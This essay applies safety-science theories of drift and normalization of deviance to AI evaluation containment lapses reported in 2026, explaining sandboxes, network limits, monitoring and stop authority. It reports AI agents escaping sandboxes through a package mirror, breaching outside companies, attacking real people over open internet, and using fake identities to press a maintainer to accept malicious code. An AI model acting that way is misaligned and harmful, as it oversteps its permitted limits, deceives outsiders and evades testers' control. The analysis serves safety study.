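# How production pressure erodes the safeguards around AI evaluation environments

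## Test environments for AI models and what keeps them closed

An evaluation environment is the set of machines, network rules, tasks and monitoring in which a company or institute tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many current models are agents, which are language models that run commands, write and execute programs, and work toward a goal over many steps. An agent can act on any computer it can reach, so its testers need safeguards, which are technical or organizational measures that keep a test from affecting the outside world. A containment lapse occurs when a model under test acts on systems outside the intended limits.

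In July and August 2026, three American developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models, disclosed such lapses. The developers were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Meta, which owns Facebook. In most of the cases, a model broke into a real organization's systems while trying to solve a test exercise. Yet engineers have long isolated untrusted software, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this as a mature problem in software engineering. The lapses therefore raise a question about organizations as well as models: how does a group that knows how to close a test end up running one that is partly open? Researchers in safety science, which studies how accidents arise in hazardous work, have long looked for answers in the pressure to deliver faster and cheaper.

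### Why labs test with the filters off

Developers test a model before release to find out what it can do and which protections the public version will need. In cybersecurity, they test how far the model could get if someone used it to break into a computer network.

Public versions of the strongest models carry filters against use in cyberattacks. The main kind is the classifier, an additional program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks material that looks like an attack. A test run with the classifier on mostly measures the classifier rather than the model. OpenAI (2026) therefore ran its cyber tests without classifiers to estimate what it called "maximal cyber capabilities". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that testing this way is safe only if the environment keeps the model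 contained.

During testing, the environment has to provide protection that a released product also gets from other safeguards. OpenAI gave a rough estimate of the difference in its technical report on the July incident. The company built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the model did this less than one percent as often with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public coding product as it did with the generic instructions that researchers use.

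That figure concerns instructions and surrounding software, not classifiers. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, but an instruction to stay within bounds would seem to distort the results much less. Testers may leave out such an instruction only because the research set-up never included it. "Safeguards off" can therefore mean that safeguards were removed because the test required it, or that nobody added them.

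### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a network. The model receives a fictional scenario, for example that it works for a made-up company, and has to break into the right machine and retrieve the flag. Anthropic does not specify which method the model should use. A grader can check for the flag automatically, so the test is easy to repeat thousands of times.

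Models have become very good at these exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion takes dozens of connected steps across many machines.

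A cyber range is one kind of test environment. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency, defines it as an interactive simulation of an organization's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI model Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved AISI's other range, which no model had done before.

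Each such result pushes testers toward more realistic environments. AISI pointed out that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it planned harder ones. Realistic environments usually have more software and more connections. They can also give the model access to the real internet, since a human attacker would have it.

### The layers of a closed test, and their price

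Testers rely on several layers of safeguards because any one may fail. Each layer also burdens the people who run the test.

The innermost layer is the sandbox, an isolated computing space meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems. AISI's toolkit offers sandboxes of different strengths. Containers are light and quick to set up, but they share the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and AISI reserves its strongest version for high-risk tests. Virtual machines need more computing power and take more work to set up. Building good sandboxes from scratch is also slow. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, adopted AISI's software partly because its features, including secure sandboxes, "would take us months to build ourselves", according to AISI. A sandbox that forbids too much also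 makes the test less informative, because it prevents the model from using tools that the test is supposed to measure.

Limits on outbound network traffic add a layer of containment around the sandbox. The strictest rule is to allow none, but this makes tests less realistic and less convenient, because agents often need to download tools or consult documentation, and a human attacker would do both. OpenAI varied the rules by workload in its research environment. Some workloads had no internet access, while others had limited browsing or could install software. The company described this as a balance between security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI gave agents open internet access in the range test that led to its disclosure.

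Some shared services connect a sandbox indirectly to the outside. The usual example is a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of common software so that a sandbox never has to contact a public download site. A mirror reduces direct contact with the internet and makes installation more reliable, but it needs an outside connection of its own, and many tests use the same mirror. At OpenAI, many workloads also shared a single credential for it. In July 2026 the company's models got out of their sandbox through flaws in this service. Closing this route fully means loading every package in advance or giving each test its own restricted access, and either choice adds work for engineers whose experiments used to run without that work.

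Task instructions are also a safeguard, because a model can respect a boundary only if someone has described it correctly. In a notice on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) said that AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access when there was. The task must also be solvable. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cyber test behind its July incident, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board. To get instructions right, someone has to compare the prompt with the actual network and work through the exercise by the intended route, which takes hours of skilled labor per task and produces no publishable result.

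Monitoring is meant to detect failures in the other safeguards. It covers network logs and transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's reasoning and actions. There are too many records to read by hand. Anthropic's review after the OpenAI disclosure, for example, covered 141,006 test runs. Software, often another model, has to read them, which takes computing power, and people have to respond to its false alarms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitors of this kind that already ran on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the cyber tests in which the incident happened. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The estimate is for the system as it stood after the incident, so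 it may overstate what the earlier monitors would have caught.

An alarm is of little use unless someone has stop authority, which is both the recognized right and the practical ability to halt a test. A person can have the right without the ability. *Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) describes a car plant whose workers could officially stop the assembly line when something went wrong. A worker who did so became known as the "weak link" and felt they had let colleagues down, so in practice the right barely existed. In an AI lab, a halt discards computing time and delays everyone waiting for results. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that takes some of this pressure off individuals. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building tools that let responders halt all tests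 of a given type at once. Without such tools, a person with full permission to stop a test may still lose time finding out what to switch off.

### What production pressure is

Each of these burdens gives someone a reason to accept a little less protection. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, costs and competitors to deliver sooner or with less effort. In medicine, the anesthesiologist David Gaba and colleagues defined it in 1994 as overt or covert pressures and incentives on staff to put production ahead of safety. In their survey, 49 percent of anesthesiologists had seen a colleague pressured to work in a way they considered unsafe. Carayon, an industrial engineer who quotes this definition, distinguishes production pressure from time pressure, which means only that a task must be done quickly. A surgeon with ten minutes to stop a bleed is under time pressure without being asked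 to compromise safety.

Gaba's definition of production pressure includes the sacrifice of safety, so the statement "production pressure weakened the safeguard" is true almost by definition. This makes the definition less useful for finding causes. *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety* follows Probst and Graso in defining production pressure more neutrally, as job demands that serve operational goals of profit or efficiency. Under this definition, an organization can be under heavy production pressure and still keep every safeguard in place, so finding out whether it does requires evidence.

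Safeguards also go missing for reasons unrelated to production pressure. An organization may lack the money for a safeguard, in which case a later deadline would not help. Its staff may lack the skill to build one or to see that it is faulty, in which case they need training. Or the danger may be one that even a careful team with ample time would not have foreseen. Production pressure is a serious candidate for the cause if another week, or permission to be late, would have kept the safeguard in place.

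Real cases mix these causes. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one to the news site Axios in July 2026. A client wanted a harder cyber test built on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on the exploit market. For a small evaluator, the obstacle is a lack of money. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that one leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That company is much richer, so its suggestion looks more like a preference for a faster method.

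Surprise seems to explain only part of OpenAI's July incident. Nobody at the company knew of the flaws in the package service that its models exploited that month, though more testing might have found them. The absence of transcript monitors is harder to attribute to surprise, or to a lack of money or skill, because OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere. The cause could have been pressure, or simply a failure to recognize that a test needed monitoring.

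### Testing as a production process

Evaluation is a form of production as well as a check on product development. It has a queue of models and tasks, limited computers and staff, and a deadline, because a model's release depends on the results. No tests run while staff check whether a network is really closed.

Production pressure is best documented among third-party evaluators, the outside companies and institutes that build or run tests of a lab's models. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. They often share one access point with other testers and reach its usage limits before they can finish a thorough study. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also found that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information and little time, and warned that this can make their work less rigorous. Because labs grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have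 to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organization METR, told Axios. He attributed the short testing windows to this dependence. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill has little incentive to ask for a delay to inspect its own network.

This evidence shows that testers are short of time to measure models, but it does not prove that any of them skipped a safeguard to meet a launch date. Launch dates are also a poor explanation for some of the lapses. The model mainly responsible for OpenAI's July incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and one of the three Anthropic models was also a prototype.

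But research runs on a schedule, and stricter controls slow it down. When OpenAI tightened its controls in July, it said it did so "at the cost of research velocity", and by late August it reported significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. Some of these came from emergency repairs. The rest give a rough idea of how much time the looser controls had been saving.

### The disclosures of July and August 2026

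The safeguards failed in different ways and need different repairs, so ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* is right to argue against the common press account of the lapses as one story about models escaping.

Isolation is broken when a model defeats a barrier that its testers put in place. OpenAI's July incident is one example. In a separate case that the company had described a day earlier, a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The obvious response is to build more and stronger barriers.

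If someone leaves a path out of a test environment open by mistake, the barrier that everyone relies on does not exist. The remedy is to check the barrier before the test begins. Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, supplied the environments in which this happened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta has published the least about its case. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to August 5.

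Testers may also grant internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, because the institute had deliberately opened the network. Agents then used that access against real people and organizations. Since a stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, someone would have had to decide that the realism was no longer worth the risk, or restrict what the agents could do with the connection.

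| Date (2026) | Disclosed by | Models from | Who ran the test environment | Type of lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Broken isolation |
| July 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Broken isolation |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular | Path left open by mistake |
| August 4 | AISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI | Internet access granted on purpose |
| August 4 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Irregular | Path left open by mistake |
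| August 5 | Meta | Meta | Irregular | Path left open by mistake |

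## Migration toward the safety boundary

Many organizations that run dangerous processes become less safe, usually without deciding to. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers an influential explanation. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had studied industrial risk for several decades, read the court reports on disasters such as the Bhopal chemical leak of 1984 and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. He concluded that the disasters resulted from a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under pressure to cut costs, rather than from a coincidence of independent faults. In this migration toward the boundary, everyday work gradually moves toward the limit of safe operation as people try to reduce cost and effort, without anyone intending this.

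### Three boundaries and two gradients

The theory starts from the observation that written instructions leave people a great deal of choice. Nobody who writes a procedure can foresee every local condition, and a procedure usually covers one task while the worker has several under way. People therefore almost never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can strike by following them exactly. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often sensibly, given their workload and timing. So an investigator will find a broken rule after almost any accident, but could have found one on an ordinary day too.

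Rasmussen drew a space containing all the ways people could do a job, instead of counting broken rules. Three boundaries enclose it: the boundary of economic failure, beyond which the work costs more than the organization can afford; the boundary of unacceptable workload, beyond which the staff cannot keep up; and the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or safety boundary, beyond which people can lose control of the process.

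Inside this space, people vary their methods from day to day as conditions change. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random movement of gas molecules, but two gradients give it a direction. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do things, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both push the work toward the safety boundary. Managers see costs in every budget and staff feel their workload every day, but they may get no warning of the safety boundary until someone crosses it.

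Safety campaigns counter this migration by leading people to treat the limit as closer than it is. The distance between this perceived boundary and the real one is the error margin. Pressure to reduce cost and effort never stops, so the margin is protected only while the campaign continues. Technical improvements can also disappoint, because people tend to use up the extra margin they provide. Rasmussen gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. If the improved system also loses control more abruptly, people may end up less safe than before. Similarly, a testing team given a stronger sandbox could feel free to run riskier tests in it.

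### How layers of defense hide a lost margin

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the decisions that led to the accident. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had reduced the ship's stability. The company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew needed a different docking procedure. Managers had put the crew under time pressure, and the crew had developed unsafe habits. These decisions came from several departments and companies, each trying to work cost-effectively, and no one involved could see what all the others had decided.

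Layered defenses make the safety boundary even harder to see, because a person who weakens one defense sees no effect while the others hold. How far that person can safely weaken it also depends on what other people have done to the remaining defenses.

Suppose a test has three independent safeguards, each of which fails in one run out of 100. All three fail together in one run out of a million. If the team drops one safeguard, a harmful run becomes a hundred times as likely, at one in 10,000, but the team still has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without one. That clean record would seem to justify dropping another safeguard, after which the team should expect ten harmful runs in every thousand. Real safeguards often share weaknesses, so the true odds can be worse.

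Rasmussen concluded that layered defenses are likely to decay whenever pressure to cut costs dominates. Eventually a normal variation in someone's behavior sets off an accident. If an extra precaution had blocked that trigger, a different one would probably have caused the accident later. An investigation that stops at the triggering error is therefore of little use to designers.

### Practical drift and drift into failure

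Practical drift, one of two later theories that are easy to confuse with Rasmussen's, is the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organizations, introduced it in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which does little harm while the units operate apart. Drift becomes dangerous when they suddenly have to coordinate and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. In Iraq, the helicopters and the fighters were using different radio frequencies in the same airspace.

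Snook thus measured how far practice had moved from the written rules, while Rasmussen was concerned with how close it had come to danger. The two don't always change together. A team may become safer by abandoning a bad rule, and it can still reach the safety boundary while obeying every rule if the rules are out of date.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) applies the idea of migration, introduced in Rasmussen's paper, to whole organizations and the bodies that oversee them. It also gives more weight to how the parts of a complex system interact. One of Dekker's main examples is the Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. Over the years the airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications in steps, and the regulator had accepted the changes. Each new interval looked reasonable compared with the previous one.

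Each theory calls for different evidence. To show practical drift at an AI lab, an investigator would compare its written test procedures with what its staff do. Showing drift into failure would require a history of decisions at the lab, its contractors and its overseers. Showing migration toward the boundary would require some idea of where the limit of safe testing lies, and evidence that daily work has been moving closer to it.

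### Seeing drift before the accident

That last requirement exposes all three theories to the same objection, that drift is easy to see after an accident but hard to measure before one. An investigator who works backward from an accident will find a series of small concessions. But most organizations make small concessions and most do not have a disaster, so the same search would also find them at companies that stayed safe. The reasoning can also become circular. If investigators treat an accident as proof that an organization drifted, and a year without accidents as proof only that the drift is still hidden, no observation could count against the theory.

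Rasmussen was aware of much of this. In his diagram of the ferry accident, he notes that an analyst can easily identify the pattern afterwards, but the people making daily decisions very likely could not. He also admitted that finding the boundaries of safe operation was "still a research issue" outside well-structured systems such as power stations and chemical plants.

The best response to drift is to measure the defenses instead of waiting for accidents. Nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to learn safe design by trial and error, so they model how an accident could develop and specify the conditions for safe operation, which staff can check while the plant is running. A single defense fails often enough to yield useful data, even if all the defenses almost never fail together. Rasmussen thought that this made drift a problem of information, since "no control system will perform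 better than its measuring channel". He also expected that a team that knows where the limit is could work close to it, which may be safer than keeping a large margin that wears away unpredictably.

Teams could apply the same approach to AI test environments by checking before each run that the network is closed, the monitors are on, the prompt describes the environment correctly and the task is solvable. The share of runs that fail a check would show whether safeguards are drifting, without waiting for an accident. Teams can also test how strong a barrier is. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it described as the first benchmark to systematically evaluate whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes.

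This only partly answers the objection. A checklist can reveal that a known defense has decayed, but not that a defense nobody realized was necessary is missing. The checks also take time, so production pressure can weaken them too.

### When the boundary itself moves

In Rasmussen's diagram, the work moves while the safety boundary stays fixed. This suits a ferry, whose stability requirements stay the same from year to year. But Rasmussen recognized that technology was changing faster than management, and that legislation lagged even further behind. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) added that hazards and the means of controlling them change frequently, so an organization can no longer rely on responding to past accidents.

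AI testing is an extreme case, because the hazard is the very thing that developers are trying to make more capable. A sandbox and a set of network rules may be ample for one AI model and too weak for its successor, although nobody has touched them. The safety margin can be defined as follows:

margin = what the containment withstands − what the model can do

Containment and capability have to be measured on the same scale. Suppose the containment withstands 16 units of capability, the current AI model has 2 units, and capability doubles every four months as new models are released. The last column of the table shows what happens if the team takes a shortcut at the start that halves the containment to 8 units.

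| Months from start | Capability | Margin with containment at 16 | Margin with containment at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | 0 | −8 |

The time until the margin reaches zero is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of containment to starting capability. That is 4 × log₂(16/2) = 12 months with no change in practice, and 4 × log₂(8/2) = 8 months with the shortcut.

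Under steady exponential growth, halving the strength of containment shortens the time it remains sufficient by one doubling time, however strong it was, and doubling its strength extends that time by only one doubling time. A single large investment in security therefore provides protection for a limited period, and the team has to keep investing.

The shortcut leaves a margin of 6 if taken at the start but none if taken in month 8, so a team that took it safely last year has learned little about whether it is safe now. The margin also shrinks faster over time, by 2 units in the first four months and by 8 in the last four. A team that reviews its containment once a year would find a comfortable margin at one review and none at the next.

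In Rasmussen's original account, danger grows because people change how they work, but in this example it grows because they keep working the same way. Production pressure can contribute in either case, by leading people to take shortcuts or by leaving nobody with time to review an old decision.

Real tests do not have such tidy numbers. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that AI models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. But task length does not measure the ability to defeat containment. Each route to the outside, whether a flaw in the sandbox or an open internet connection, also has its own margin, and the smallest margin determines the overall protection.

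The definition also covers only what a model can do, which is a poor guide to how often it will misbehave. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model the institute tested for this sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The institute thought the differences between models owed much to training methods. It also warned that more capable models could do more damage when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. When the margin is zero, a lapse is therefore not certain, but safety depends on the model not trying to misbehave.

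### The AISI incident of July 25–28, 2026

Four days after that warning, AISI began a series of runs that led to its own containment lapse. It was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. According to AISI, it made 122 runs with seven models and placed the agents in virtual machines that separated them from the rest of its infrastructure. The agents ran without cyber classifiers and had open internet access. Such access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

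In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer recognized the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed narrowly and that their failure had depended on human vigilance.

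| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are less precise than they look. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The difference between the two leading models may therefore reflect what earlier agents had left online as well as differences between the models themselves.

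The activity went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had built monitoring to watch this evaluation as it ran. AISI said such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

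The institute identified several other contributing conditions. Besides leaving internet use unexplained, the prompt did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. That error cannot explain every case, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

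### How well the model fits the incident

The moving boundary best describes AISI's case. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is the left-hand case in the invented example, in which the team loses its margin without changing its practice. Open access had become the default, so a new, more capable model did not automatically prompt a new decision. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls and live monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming most testing around October 1.

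The safeguards also depended on each other in the way Rasmussen describes. AISI explained that explicit instructions to stay within bounds had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended. The institute could consider open internet access tolerable on a similar assumption. Each omission was reasonable if something else would stop the agent. When the models' training failed to do so, only general security monitoring and the alertness of strangers protected outsiders.

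It is harder to say that the boundary was invisible. AISI was measuring the growth of cyber capability more closely than most organizations, and it had already had a near miss, which it described in the July 21 publication. AISI had accidentally set a cyber task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service over the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed because the infrastructure was well built. AISI then secured its systems further.

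The near miss shared at least two conditions with the later incident, a faulty task and a route to the internet. But the near miss revealed a danger to AISI, and the repair that the institute reported protected AISI. In the July 25–28 runs, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. The safety margin around those systems held, but people outside had hardly any protection from the agents. One plausible reading is that AISI focused on protecting its own systems when it should have focused on protecting people outside. It had the means to protect them, since by its own account it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

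This judgment benefits from hindsight. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the attacks were entirely unsurprising given open internet access and disabled classifiers, but he wrote this the day after the disclosure. The near miss is stronger evidence because the institute had published it before the runs began.

Rasmussen's theory fits less well on migration itself. AISI kept a long-standing arrangement for too long, and its account does not describe a gradual loosening of practice. The theory's two gradients are also hard to find. Letting agents download their own tools may well have saved staff effort, but no published evidence shows that this was why the institute opened the network. AISI also has no product to sell, so the boundary of economic failure is an awkward fit, although the institute itself had warned in July that pressure to move quickly could hamper evaluators'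 checks.

Practical drift does not fit any better, because the staff were following the institute's standard configuration. Comparing written procedure with actual practice would have revealed no problem with the internet access.

Finally, Rasmussen's theory does not account for hazards that pursue a goal. An overloaded ferry does not try to capsize, but the agents in these runs kept searching for routes to the flag after the intended ones had failed. In October, AISI (2026) found that alignment failures had contributed to the incident. Two equally capable models could therefore pose very different risks in the same environment. The institute nevertheless maintained that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A model's capability is therefore the right standard for judging containment, even though capability alone cannot explain why one model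 attacked strangers and another did not.

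## Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle. While Rasmussen studied how close everyday work had come to danger, Vaughan studied how close the people doing the work thought they were, and how they had come to think so. AISI left an old decision about internet access unexamined for too long, but some organizations examine their warning signs carefully and repeatedly and still continue toward an accident.

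### The O-ring decisions before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed, and hot gas burned through the wall of a booster. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had seen O-ring damage on shuttle flights for years. It also found that in a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, had argued against going ahead because of the forecast cold, and that NASA managers had launched anyway.

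The commission's report suggested that managers under pressure to launch on time had knowingly taken a risk and broken internal rules to do it. Vaughan at first accepted this and chose the case as an example of organizational misconduct (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004). In the thirteenth month of the project, she compared the three most controversial apparent violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the staff had followed the rules. She rejected the misconduct hypothesis and began to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using sources that included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

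The same five steps recurred from launch to launch. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of potential danger. NASA formally acknowledged the added risk. The engineers analyzed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The first acceptance produced a numerical engineering standard for tolerable damage. When the next mission returned safely, that standard became a precedent for future flights with damage.

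Once people accept a finding, it becomes the precedent they compare the next one with. Suppose engineers stop to investigate only when damage is more than 20 percent worse than the worst they have already accepted. If each case is exactly 20 percent worse than the one before, they never stop, and after ten steps the damage is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the original. If they had kept comparing with the original case, they would have stopped at the second step, when the damage reached 1.44 times the original. The numbers are invented, and NASA's limits came from engineering analysis rather than a fixed percentage, but the example shows how a group can come to accept much worse damage through increases that each look small.

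### Group culture, production and structural secrecy

Vaughan's explanation has three parts, and she argues that none of them would have been sufficient alone.

The belief that the damage was acceptable came from the culture of the group that worked on the boosters. Managers and engineers formed it together, case by case, because the signals they received were hard to read. Some signals were mixed, as when a flight came back with damage, engineers made a repair, and several clean flights followed. Others were weak because the damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, the signals became routine, and their regularity suggested that the boosters were behaving as predicted. The O-rings also did not stand out from the rest of the shuttle, because many parts showed anomalies on every mission and more than 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 components had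 the same official failure-severity rating as the boosters.

The culture of production, as Vaughan calls it, explains why the group kept resolving its doubts in favor of flying. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budgets at the start of the shuttle program and judged the program by its efficiency. NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to keep their funding. Engineers didn't need an order to compromise, since their profession had taught them to expect trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety. One booster manager told Vaughan of spending far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. Losing a booster at sea because its parachutes failed was expensive, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

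Schedule pressure did its damage mainly where the evidence was unclear. Vaughan notes in a later essay, *System Effects*, that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. It did not stop them for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating.

The third part, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. Vaughan defines it as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". It can happen without anyone hiding anything. NASA held a four-level review before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. At the top, the risk assessment had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Senior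 officials had only the group's own analysis to check its conclusion against, so they ratified it.

NASA's internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and authority, and could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers. An external safety panel was independent but visited rarely, and it heard about a problem only if the engineers already considered it serious. Everyone knew that the O-rings were being damaged, but the people with the power to intervene did not know how serious the damage was.

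### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than deliberate wrongdoing. Much of her case rests on terms that NASA staff and outsiders understood differently. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" in the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase in charts for other parts of the shuttle. She also found a document from before the first flight explaining that some risk would always remain in an experimental vehicle and that engineers had to record whether they judged it acceptable. NASA staff took the phrase to mean that someone had carried out the safety procedure.

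The commission similarly misunderstood waivers. After extensive O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager then waived it before every remaining flight up to *Challenger*. Commission members thought the manager had ignored a ban on flying, but under NASA's rules, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that allowed an exception after that review.

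Vaughan's reading of the original documents also weakened the evidence for a long struggle between cautious engineers and reckless managers. According to the commission, Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. Ray had written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and he later joined the team that changed it. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. The booster engineers who objected that night had earlier had a launch delayed by two months, which they could hardly have done in an organization that always put schedule first.

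On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that the cold made the flight unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan argues that the disaster happened because everyone in the debate followed the usual rules about evidence and rank.

Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because if culture and structure explain every decision, it is hard to see where anyone could have chosen differently, although Boisjoly himself had tried. Following a rule also doesn't show that the rule was sound, and one that lets a manager waive the same safety constraint flight after flight may itself be the problem. Vaughan's documents are strong evidence that managers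 did not habitually break rules, but weaker evidence on whether those who heard the engineers' objections that night gave them a fair hearing.

The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 gives some support to Vaughan's explanation. After *Challenger*, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, and NASA rewrote many procedures. But it did not give its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had called for. Seventeen years later, NASA lost *Columbia* after years of accepting that foam broke off and struck the shuttle. If bad managers had been the main cause of the first accident, replacing them should have prevented the second. The board that investigated *Columbia* found that the two accidents had nearly the same organizational causes. But its agreement with Vaughan is not fully independent, because she worked on its staff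 and it used her book for the comparison.

### What counts as normalization

People now apply the term to almost any lax practice. If it is to explain an incident, a case should meet four conditions drawn from Vaughan's account:

- **Standard:** the group already had a standard for the situation.
- **Notice:** someone in the group noticed the departure from it.
- **Reinterpretation:** the group came to regard the departure as acceptable.
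- **New norm:** the group judged the next departure against what it had already accepted.

Normalization differs from ordinary rule-breaking, in which people know they are doing something the group forbids, because it requires them to reinterpret the departure as acceptable. If nobody noticed the departure, the explanation is ignorance, not normalization, and better monitoring alone might have prevented the harm.

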